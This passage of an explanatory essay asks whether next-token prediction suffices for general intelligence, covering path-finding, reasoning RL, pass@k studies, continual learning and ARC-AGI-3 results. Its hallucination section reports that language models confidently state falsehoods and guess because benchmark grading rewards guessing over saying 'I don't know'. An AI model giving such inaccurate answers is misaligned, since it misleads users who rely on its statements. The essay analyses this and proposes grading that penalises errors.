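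Another solution lists each arm's connections in order in the prompt, though still mixed with those of other arms. The shortcut remains, so it cannot be the only reason for the failure. Frydenlund argues that the task is hard because it is so simple that it leaves the network no easier subtasks to learn from. Results on the binary trees of Huang and colleagues support this, since the trees present a real choice at every step and next-token training makes progress on them. Frydenlund's solutions refute the claim that standard training cannot learn such tasks at all, but they become less reliable as graphs grow, so they don't show that it learns large ones well.

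The failure also depends on whether the network reads the graph in its prompt or has memorised it. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had networks memorise the connections of one graph during training. The networks also practised finding paths to three-quarters of the endpoints. They could then choose the right first step towards the rest, with accuracy as high as 100 percent on some graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. This worked even when the researchers trained them on the first step alone, which the earlier argument implies should take exponential time to learn.

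The networks seem to have succeeded because they learned similar internal representations for nodes on the same arm, instead of storing the connections as a plain list. This let them match the goal to the right first node without going through the nodes in between. Noroozizadeh and colleagues do not fully understand why training produces this arrangement. They had to present each connection in both directions to get it on large graphs, and they describe results for similar reasoning in natural language as mixed. Still, a researcher who helped design the path-finding task has now shown that next-token training can succeed on a version of it, so the original result is a poor basis for general claims about planning.

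### What a model can compute and what training finds

The path-finding networks failed at something they were able to compute. Frydenlund's earlier paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), proves that transformers of this kind can represent a solution. Cao and Vempala's theorem on next-token training implies that a suitable network with the lowest possible loss would get nearly every path right, because a small program can easily check whether a path reaches its goal. But the theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss, and in the path-finding task ordinary training gets stuck above it.

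Cao and Vempala's factoring example shows a different kind of failure, one that more training or a better training task would not fix. When a text gives a number before its prime factors, the model has to factor the number to predict what comes next. Even 10403, which is 101 × 103, takes 26 attempts to factor by dividing by one prime after another. Multiplying two 300-digit primes is still quick, but no known method could recover them from their product on an ordinary computer in any reasonable time.

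People cannot factor such numbers either, so this limit does not separate language models from human intelligence. It matters for ordinary writing because authors often state a result before explaining it, or leave out the work that led to it. A network trained on such text has to predict conclusions when the preceding text lacks the steps that would make them easy to predict.

Chain of thought can supply those steps. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence before it produces the first word of an answer. If it writes intermediate results first, it can go through all its layers again for each new token and build on what it has written. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that this enlarges the range of problems transformers can solve. If the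 length of the reasoning can grow polynomially with the length of the input, that range includes every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

That result is about what some setting of the weights could do. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) addresses learning, and shows that even very simple next-token predictors can learn any efficient computation if the training text spells out its intermediate steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this doesn't contradict their result, because their training answers never include the backward path before the first step. A model that wrote "4, 9, 3, 7" as its reasoning could then copy the path in reverse.

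Chain of thought therefore removes the obstacle in the path-finding task and makes it practical to factor 10403, but it doesn't help with the product of two 300-digit primes, because the reasoning would be impossibly long. For the sufficiency claim, Malach's condition is the harder one to meet, because much human text leaves out the intermediate steps. Developers can write the missing steps, or use reinforcement learning to reward a model for finding steps that work.

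### Answers that look probable

Next-token training can also affect how well a model uses the skills it has learned. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tried to predict the weaknesses of language models from the task they were trained to do. One of their tests used rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". The decoding steps are the same whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a random series of words, but GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was probable text and only 13 percent when it was improbable.

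One would expect this from a system that combines uncertain evidence with a strong prior towards what people usually write. Suppose a model's decoding favours the correct word over a similar one by five to one, but the similar word is twenty times more common in that context. If the model weighs both, it will prefer the wrong word by four to one. This tendency helps when a user's message contains spelling mistakes, but it causes errors when the right answer is unusual, as it may be in original research or in a program with an odd but deliberate feature.

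McCoy and colleagues also found it remarkable that GPT-4, a system trained on next-word prediction, could decode the cipher at all. Their follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which did much better than earlier models on many of the tests but showed the same qualitative pattern. They thought o1's training probably still included next-word prediction, which would explain why the pattern persisted. The two papers establish that the effect can survive reasoning training, but they tested models that are now old, so they don't establish how large it is in the systems of 2026.

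### Why models guess

Language models also hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods as facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) argues that pre-training causes some of this even if the training text contains no errors. The paper compares writing true statements with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. A language model can serve as a judge if we accept the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. If no such judge can be reliable, the model must also write falsehoods.

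Under their bound, a pre-trained model gives false answers at least about twice as often as this judge would be wrong on an even mixture of true and false statements. If the judge is wrong 10 percent of the time, at least about 20 percent of the model's answers will be false. The bound includes correction terms, which are small when a question has many more plausible wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning they match actual frequencies.

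Birthdays are a good example because nobody can work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20 percent wrong. Statisticians commonly use the share of facts that appear only once in a sample to estimate how many it has missed. More text can therefore reduce the problem, but there will always be obscure facts that few people have written down.

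A model could avoid hallucinating entirely by always writing "I don't know", but it would have a very high loss, because people who write about someone's birthday usually give a date. Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

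On a 100-question test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, a model that knows 60 answers and abstains on the rest would score 60. A model that knows only 55 but guesses the other 45, and gets a fifth of them right, would score 64 despite giving 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models how confident they need to be to answer and deducting points for errors accordingly. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At 90 percent the penalty is nine points, so a model gains on average only from answers that are more than 90 percent likely to be right.

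Developers can change the choices that cause this part of the problem, and the K2 Team tried to do so by separately training its model in when to abstain. The lower bound applies to a model answering from what it learned in pre-training, but a model with a search tool can look up a birthday it never learned.

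## Whether learning from human text limits a model to human ability

According to another argument, language models would be limited to human ability even if training removed every failure described so far. They learn to predict what people write, so a perfect one would write as people do, mistakes included, and could at best match its authors. A model that writes about chemistry like a chemist and about contracts like a lawyer would know more than any one person, but in each field it would be no better than the people it learned from. This limit would rule out AGI under OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming people, but not under definitions that only require matching them.

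### Predicting people and outdoing them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replies in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. One of his examples, like Cao and Vempala's, is a product followed by its prime factors. Another is the results section of a scientific paper, which reports an outcome the scientists may have been unable to predict. People also spend hours writing and revising texts that the network has to predict with a fixed number of layers per token.

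Mistakes are also harder to predict than to make, because predicting which mistake a particular person will make next requires knowing that person very well. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who convincingly plays someone's errors without being prone to them herself.

Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". Commenters objected that people don't perform their own tasks perfectly either, so it makes little sense to compare perfect prediction with ordinary human performance. According to one commenter, Yudkowsky retreated to the claim that being human is not enough to solve the training task. That weaker claim still answers part of the argument that human text limits a model to human ability, because a network that already predicts as well as a person can lower its loss further by predicting better, although the claim doesn't establish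 that any network gets that far.

Rough evidence suggests that networks have reached human level at predicting text. Chinchilla's result on Wikipedia is equivalent to about 0.66 bits per character, near the low end of the range Shannon estimated from people's guesses. But the two tests used different texts and alphabets, and Chinchilla may well have seen much of Wikipedia in training.

Superhuman prediction does not necessarily lead to superhuman action. A perfect predictor of amateur chess would predict amateurs' blunders better than a grandmaster could. But if it played by sampling moves from its predictions, it would blunder as often as the amateurs do.

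In 2023, Patel put the ceiling argument to Sutskever, who suggested getting around it by asking a good enough network what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, the network might be able to extrapolate, because it has learned from ordinary people how thoughts and characteristics lead to behaviour. Sutskever thought this should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

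He offered no experiment to support this claim about superhuman action. Training scores a model only on existing text. When a novel introduces a genius, the novelist writes the words that follow, and a model can predict them well without being a genius. Cao and Vempala's guarantee doesn't cover such a prompt either.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested in *Transcendence* whether a model that only imitates people can outplay them. They trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in game records from Lichess, an online chess site. The three networks learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. At a temperature close to zero, the first two networks played at a level of about 1500, well above anyone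 in their training data, but the third did not outplay the people it learned from.

At a temperature of 1, the ceiling argument is correct. Zhang and colleagues prove it for an idealised case in which all the players face the same positions. A perfectly trained model makes each move as often as its teachers do on average, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which cannot be better than the best teacher's.

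Lowering the temperature turns this average into something like a majority vote. Suppose players find the best move in a position 40 percent of the time and spread their other choices evenly over six bad moves, at 10 percent each. A model that has learned these frequencies plays the best move 40 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, and almost always at a temperature near zero. But if 60 percent of the players make the same mistake, the low-temperature model almost always makes it too.

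The players' mistakes therefore have to differ. The third network may have failed to surpass its teachers because their mistakes were too similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. The moves in the 1500 data were indeed less varied, though the researchers could measure this only in positions that occurred often.

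The experiment refutes the general claim that an imitator cannot outperform its teachers. But the network's play was superhuman only compared with those teachers. The network trained on players rated up to 1000 would still have lost more often than it won against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. The paper also cautions that averaging out errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

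### Rewarding the result

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids the ceiling argument in a different way, because the model no longer has to match human text. The best-known example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). Its researchers had a pre-trained model attempt mathematics and coding problems without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations. A correct solution earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0 (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*).

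The training program compares several attempts at the same problem. It gives each attempt an advantage, A, which depends on its reward, r:

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong attempts.

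This formula doesn't depend on what a person would have written, so a line of reasoning that no human would think of earns the full reward if it leads to the right answer. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek says its model learned, without following human examples, strategies such as checking its own work.

This first model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9 percent on a mathematics benchmark, Nature Asia reports. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek made a second version, R1. DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with further fine-tuning, according to the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same benchmark, so the human-like examples and extra stages improved its mathematics only slightly.

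### Whether the ability was already there

R1-Zero's score does not reveal whether reinforcement learning created its ability or only made an existing one more reliable. To separate the two, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it at least once is

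1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 2 percent of attempts will almost always fail if it gets only one attempt. With 256 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once (its pass@256) is 1 − 0.98^256, or 99.4 percent. A model with a high pass@256 and a low pass@1 can find the right reasoning but rarely does so on any single attempt.

The table shows Yue and colleagues' results from training Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on competition mathematics. Omni-MATH is the harder of the two benchmarks.

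| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training greatly raised the model's success rate on the first attempt but, if it went on for long enough, slightly reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. This can happen if training concentrates on whatever already works. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems on 2 percent of attempts. If training raises one success rate to 90 percent and lowers the other to zero, average pass@1 (the chance of success in one attempt) rises from 2 to 45 percent, while average pass@256 (the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts) falls from 99.4 to 50 percent.

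Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25, so its successes were not just lucky guesses. On 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 and a trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. They concluded that the base model sets the limit on what current training of this kind can achieve.

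Some of their own results don't support their claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones. After 150 steps, the model trained with the method in the table did slightly better than the base model on MATH500, even with 256 attempts. Models trained with three of the six algorithms they compared also finished just above the base model on Omni-MATH. The evidence for a shrinking range comes mainly from longer training and from other benchmarks, including one where a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

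The advantage formula helps explain why expansion is difficult. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn. In their experiments on five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points. When they also fine-tuned the models on a few solutions from a teacher, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, but the new reasoning came from imitating the teacher. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model could exceed its original range by training on the written reasoning of a stronger model.

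### Arguments that reinforcement learning adds ability

One reply is that the training runs were too short or too narrow. A method called ProRL trains for more steps on more varied tasks, and its developers claim that it extends what a model can solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a team that cancelled a long run of this kind. With 64 attempts per problem, the team's base model had solved 20 of 30 problems. Its trained model had solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The report warns that the test was small and that the team never tried ProRL's recipe, so the result is weak evidence against ProRL.

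*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. Suppose a model gets one of eight attempts at a problem right. If that is its true success rate, it is already practically certain to solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it can narrow the model's range of approaches, leaving it unable to solve other problems it once could.

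In their experiments, the model began solving some problems early in training that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. A model can fail a problem eight times and still solve it within 256 attempts, so some of these problems were already solvable, though rarely solved.

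A more controlled experiment helps reconcile the two sides. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what is in commercial models' pre-training data, so Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, improved pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost always failed. Reinforcement learning therefore added ability when the practice problems were slightly too hard for the model. The skill carried over to problems with a different kind of story only if pre-training had included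 some examples of that kind, and about 1 percent of the pre-training data was enough.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how greater reliability on individual steps can produce new abilities. Suppose a problem has five steps and a model gets each right 20 percent of the time. It solves the whole problem on 0.03 percent of attempts, and has an 8 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 80 percent, it solves the whole problem on 33 percent of attempts, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

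This doesn't help when the model lacks the right idea altogether. The benchmark *OMEGA* (2025) includes mathematics problems that require a different strategy from the ones in training, and reinforcement learning left accuracy on most of these near zero. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes that training can never reach an answer to which the base model gives a probability of exactly zero. But the probability is usually tiny rather than zero, so success depends on whether training can make the missing idea likely enough to turn up in a feasible number of attempts.

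### The mathematics of 2026

Most of these experiments used models with a few billion parameters. Frontier systems' results in mathematics are a more direct test of the limit. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5 percent. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent that September, then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved. The two scores are not directly comparable, since Epoch had corrected the set and reduced it from 50 problems to 43. Each problem's author also already knew the answer, so although a perfect score is probably beyond any single mathematician, it doesn't show that a model has surpassed mathematicians as a group.

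The Erdős problems that language models have solved are a better test of this limit, because a model cannot copy a solution that nobody has written. But these problems vary widely in difficulty and in how much attention they have received. Solving one that few people had tried takes originality but doesn't prove superhuman ability, and an overlooked solution may already exist in the literature.

OpenAI made a much larger claim in October 2026, when it published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), which presents 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the manuscripts include a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, for one special class of objects. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check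 every step, and OpenAI says the others could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that the statement the computer checked matches the manuscript's claim.

The manuscripts are weak evidence for any particular discovery until mathematicians have examined them. Just a few correct and important ones would refute the ceiling argument for mathematics. But they would not show that next-token pre-training was enough, because outsiders cannot tell how much reinforcement learning, the harness or a large number of attempts contributed.

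### Prediction as a starting point

A model trained in this way still writes by predicting the next token, but its probabilities are no longer simply estimates of what people would write. The change may be modest, since Yue and colleagues found that a trained model's solutions were quite likely under a base model, although they checked this on only two problems.

If the base model already has the ability, next-token training alone must have produced it, which partly supports the sufficiency claim. But a model that needs hundreds of attempts is useful only if something else can recognise the correct one, and pre-training does not supply a reliable checker. If reinforcement learning adds new abilities, the sufficiency claim loses this partial support.

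The claim that pre-training is a foundation for later learning is well supported in either case. A model without pre-training would produce random tokens, which would practically never form a correct proof, so there would be nothing to reward. In these experiments, imitation makes the later learning possible, although Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejects it even as a starting point.

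It is less certain how far this method reaches beyond subjects with checkable answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites evidence that when models learn to reason from verifiable rewards, that reasoning helps much less with general questions than with problems like those they trained on. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but it may take years to find out whether a business plan or a medical treatment works.

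## Learning from experience, contact with the physical world, and proposed alternatives

People often learn whether a treatment or business plan works by trying it, and they remember the result. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it can do the same kind of job a thousand times without getting better at it. Several well-known researchers think an AGI would need something that more text and practice problems cannot supply, though they disagree about what that is.

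### Learning on the job

Patel (2025) bases his argument in the essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* on the more than a hundred hours he had spent building language-model tools for his podcast. He gave the models simple jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips to post. He rated their work 5 out of 10, but was more bothered that it stayed at that level. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, whereas he could only rewrite a model's instructions. He compares this to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes notes for the next student, who has also never played.

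The missing ability is continual learning, or lasting improvement from experience after deployment. Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Models could do many parts of a job, but they couldn't build up the workplace knowledge that makes an employee useful.

Models do learn within a session, as Patel acknowledges. When he rewrites a bad paragraph and shows the model his version, its next suggestions improve. This is in-context learning, in which the weights don't change but the correction stays in the input and affects everything the model writes afterwards. The improvement disappears when the session ends, unless the harness saves something from it.

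How far saved text can replace lasting learning depends partly on how much there is to save. The K2-Horizon models can take in 512,000 tokens at once. A job that produced 20,000 tokens of relevant messages, documents and corrections each working day would reach that limit in about five weeks. The harness would then have to drop the oldest material, summarise it, or store it somewhere the model can search. Patel found that summaries lose important details. Claude Code often undid an optimisation that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expects this problem to be worse outside software, where less of what a worker knows is written down.

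Developers could instead update the weights as the system works. In a reply to Patel's essay, one of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, suggested that companies might fine-tune their models every week, and eventually every day, on data from real jobs. One obstacle is that training a network on something new often damages what it learned earlier.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. In his view, AI systems have a weaker form of the same ability, as they are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt. He also thought other weaknesses were holding models back more on most useful tasks, since agents at the time could not match a programmer given three hours. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached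 a 50 percent time horizon of nearly five hours on METR's tests, so those weaknesses now hold models back less, and learning on the job is more likely to be the bottleneck than it was.

In December 2025, Patel noted that AI companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, according to the forum post *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that this training was pointless if models would soon learn such things on the job, and that AGI was not imminent if they wouldn't.

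The dilemma overlooks the fact that a trained model can be copied. Suppose a model needs a thousand times as much practice as a person to learn an accounting program that 100,000 offices use. The developer only has to train it once, so the training per office is a hundredth of one person's practice. Greenblatt expects companies to make up for slow learning this way. Copying helps with skills that many workplaces share, but not with one client's preferences or the reason a particular team abandoned a project. A system trained this way might do most economically valuable work and still score zero for storing new memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

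Patel's distinction between intelligence and usefulness also fits Zvi's assessment of a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, a newsletter issue from December 2026, he judged the model intelligent but in many ways less useful than its predecessor. This is one user's impression, but it suggests that a more capable model isn't always a better assistant.

### Sutton's objection to starting from text

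Richard Sutton would make continual learning the basis of the whole system. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) describe agents that learn over months or years from a continuous stream of actions and results. David Silver led DeepMind's work on the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He has since left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised a seed round of about a billion dollars (*Era of Experience*, 2026).

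Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measured results. A health assistant could learn from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. If a human expert instead judges the advice beforehand, the agent cannot discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They admit that a single measurement would be a poor guide to what a user wants. They propose a second network that selects and combines measurements to suit the user's goal and changes when the user is dissatisfied.

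Many of these results take a long time to arrive. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel gives the example of a start-up whose founder may wait ten years for a payout. Sutton's answer is temporal difference learning, a method he helped to invent. The agent keeps an estimate, V, of the total reward it can expect from its current situation, and updates it after each step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

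Here s is the old situation, s′ the new one, r any reward received in between, α the size of the adjustment, and γ a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose success counts as a reward of 1 and the founder's estimated chance of success rises from 10 to 15 percent after the founder signs a customer. With no immediate reward and no discounting, the expression in brackets is 0.05, and the agent can use it straight away to reinforce whatever it did to win the customer. This works only if the estimates are good. A chess program can improve its estimates over millions of games, while an agent running an unusual business would have few comparable cases to learn from.

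Sutton goes further in the interview, saying that language models have no goal, since predicting tokens doesn't change the world, and that without a goal nothing they say is right or wrong. Patel replies that a model trained to solve olympiad problems does have the goal of solving them. Sutton accepts that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considers mathematics a special case because its consequences can be computed, whereas the consequences of actions in the world have to be learned. This concession means that his objection applies to training on text alone, and it leaves open how far reinforcement learning can extend beyond mathematics.

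He also says that language models predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. This describes pre-training too narrowly, because the model assigns probabilities to everything in a document, including the other speaker's replies and a program's output. He is right that a wrong prediction leaves a deployed model's weights unchanged. But the model can adjust in context, and Silver and Sutton count this as learning in a footnote to their essay, where they say that an agent may adapt "by any means", including in context. In the interview, though, Sutton says that a continual learner would put what it learns into its weights.

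The most important dispute for the foundation claim is whether text is a good place to start. Sutton says starting with text need not be bad in principle, but in practice researchers who build in human knowledge become attached to it and lose to those who rely on learning and computation. He says he is speculating about why. His best example is AlphaZero, which surpassed AlphaGo without the human games that AlphaGo had learned from.

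AlphaZero had something to learn from at the start because even random moves in Go eventually produce a winner. Most work doesn't offer that advantage, and a language model without pre-training wouldn't have it either. AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's main example from mathematics, first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. It learned mostly from experience but began with human work, which is consistent with the foundation claim.

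In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that imitation is simply reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. The mathematics largely supports him. Suppose a model draws a token and earns a reward of 1 if it matches the training text and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected reward is p, the probability it gave to the correct token. If ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest, then

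∇p = p × ∇log p

Next-token training follows ∇log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. Rewarding the model for producing that token pushes the weights in the same direction, but when p is 0.01, the update is on average a hundred times weaker. Sutton's objection still applies, because under teacher forcing the model is never trained on what would have followed from its own choice.

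### Learning unfamiliar games

A system that learned continually would still be of limited use if it needed thousands of examples for each lesson. Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he called a very fundamental problem. François Chollet, who had defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, had made a similar objection for years. In an interview soon after he co-founded ARC Prize, which runs his puzzle benchmarks, he said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing money and attention to language models.

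The first two versions of his benchmark, ARC-AGI, consist of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the objects are and what counts as winning, then plan a way to win. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. The score is based on how the number of actions a system takes compares with this baseline, so a system that finishes a game by trying everything scores poorly.

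When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, according to the April revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent, according to ARC Prize's July page on the model. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the same Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9 percent on a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

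| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The main difference is what the model can remember. On the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and compresses long histories so that the model can still use them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described this effect in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with summaries, the score rose to 38.3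 percent and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses and acknowledges that The Next Web's own launch coverage made the same comparison. Astra's comparable score is 62.7 percent. Critics cited in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that the higher score relied on proprietary software that rival developers cannot use. The reasoning format is OpenAI's own, but ARC Prize publishes the code for both harnesses and will now report both kinds of score.

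The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike. It may not be the fairer way to compare models with people, because a model more or less forgets its reasoning after every move, apart from its notes, while the human players could remember theirs. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The gap between Astra's two scores is also relevant to Patel's argument, because it shows how much a model can gain from keeping its own experience in context, at least over the length of a game.

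These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot learn new things efficiently. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions needed to continue to distinguish people from AI. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It recorded the rules and objects of each game in its own compact notation and used these notes to plan. This fits poorly with Sutton's remark that language models cannot predict what will happen.

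Chollet's definition also accounts for how much experience and built-in knowledge a system starts with, which the score leaves out. Astra was trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, and its training may have included games like these, since ARC Prize has made 25 of them public. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, instead trained a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on only the puzzles of the first ARC benchmark, and it solved 44 percent. He considers learning from little data an unsolved problem and ARC a good test of it, as long as language models are excluded.

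Astra's efficiency is also limited to the number of actions it takes, and doesn't extend to cost. ARC Prize paid its testers the equivalent of $12.78 per attempted game, so the $26,098 cost of Astra's best run on the Standard harness would have paid for about 2,000 attempts by people. The games are closed worlds with fixed rules, and ARC Prize says that solving them isn't proof of AGI.

ARC Prize's post, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models were only a detour. In October 2026, Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, reprinted Chollet's old remark and added that no language model had come close to the mark on his benchmark. By then Astra had scored 62.7 percent on the harder of ARC Prize's two tests. Astra had extensive training beyond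 pre-training, so its score supports the claim that next-token prediction is a foundation for general intelligence but is little evidence of whether it is sufficient.

### A child's eyes and a model's text

Yann LeCun's main objection concerns the kind of data that models learn from. In a public debate with Adam Brown, a physicist and DeepMind researcher, he compared a large language model's training data with what a four-year-old has seen. By his figures, as reported by The Decoder, the model learns from about 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. The child's optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes per second, which adds up to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the same amount of data as the model's text. Yet the child understands gravity and knows that hidden objects still exist, while no robot can clear a dinner table.

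These figures aren't quite consistent. Four years at 11 waking hours a day are about 58 million seconds, which at 20 megabytes per second gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes, about ten times LeCun's total. His total would be right for 2 megabytes per second. The larger figure would strengthen his point that a child takes in an enormous amount of data without reading anything.

However, counting bytes is a poor way to compare what two learners can learn. Most of what reaches the eye is almost the same as what reached it a moment earlier, while a page of text may contain the result of years of work. Children who are born blind receive no visual data and still learn to speak, reason and find their way around, so these abilities don't depend on the volume of visual data. Their case doesn't refute LeCun's view that intelligence needs contact with the world, because they still have touch, hearing and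 movement.

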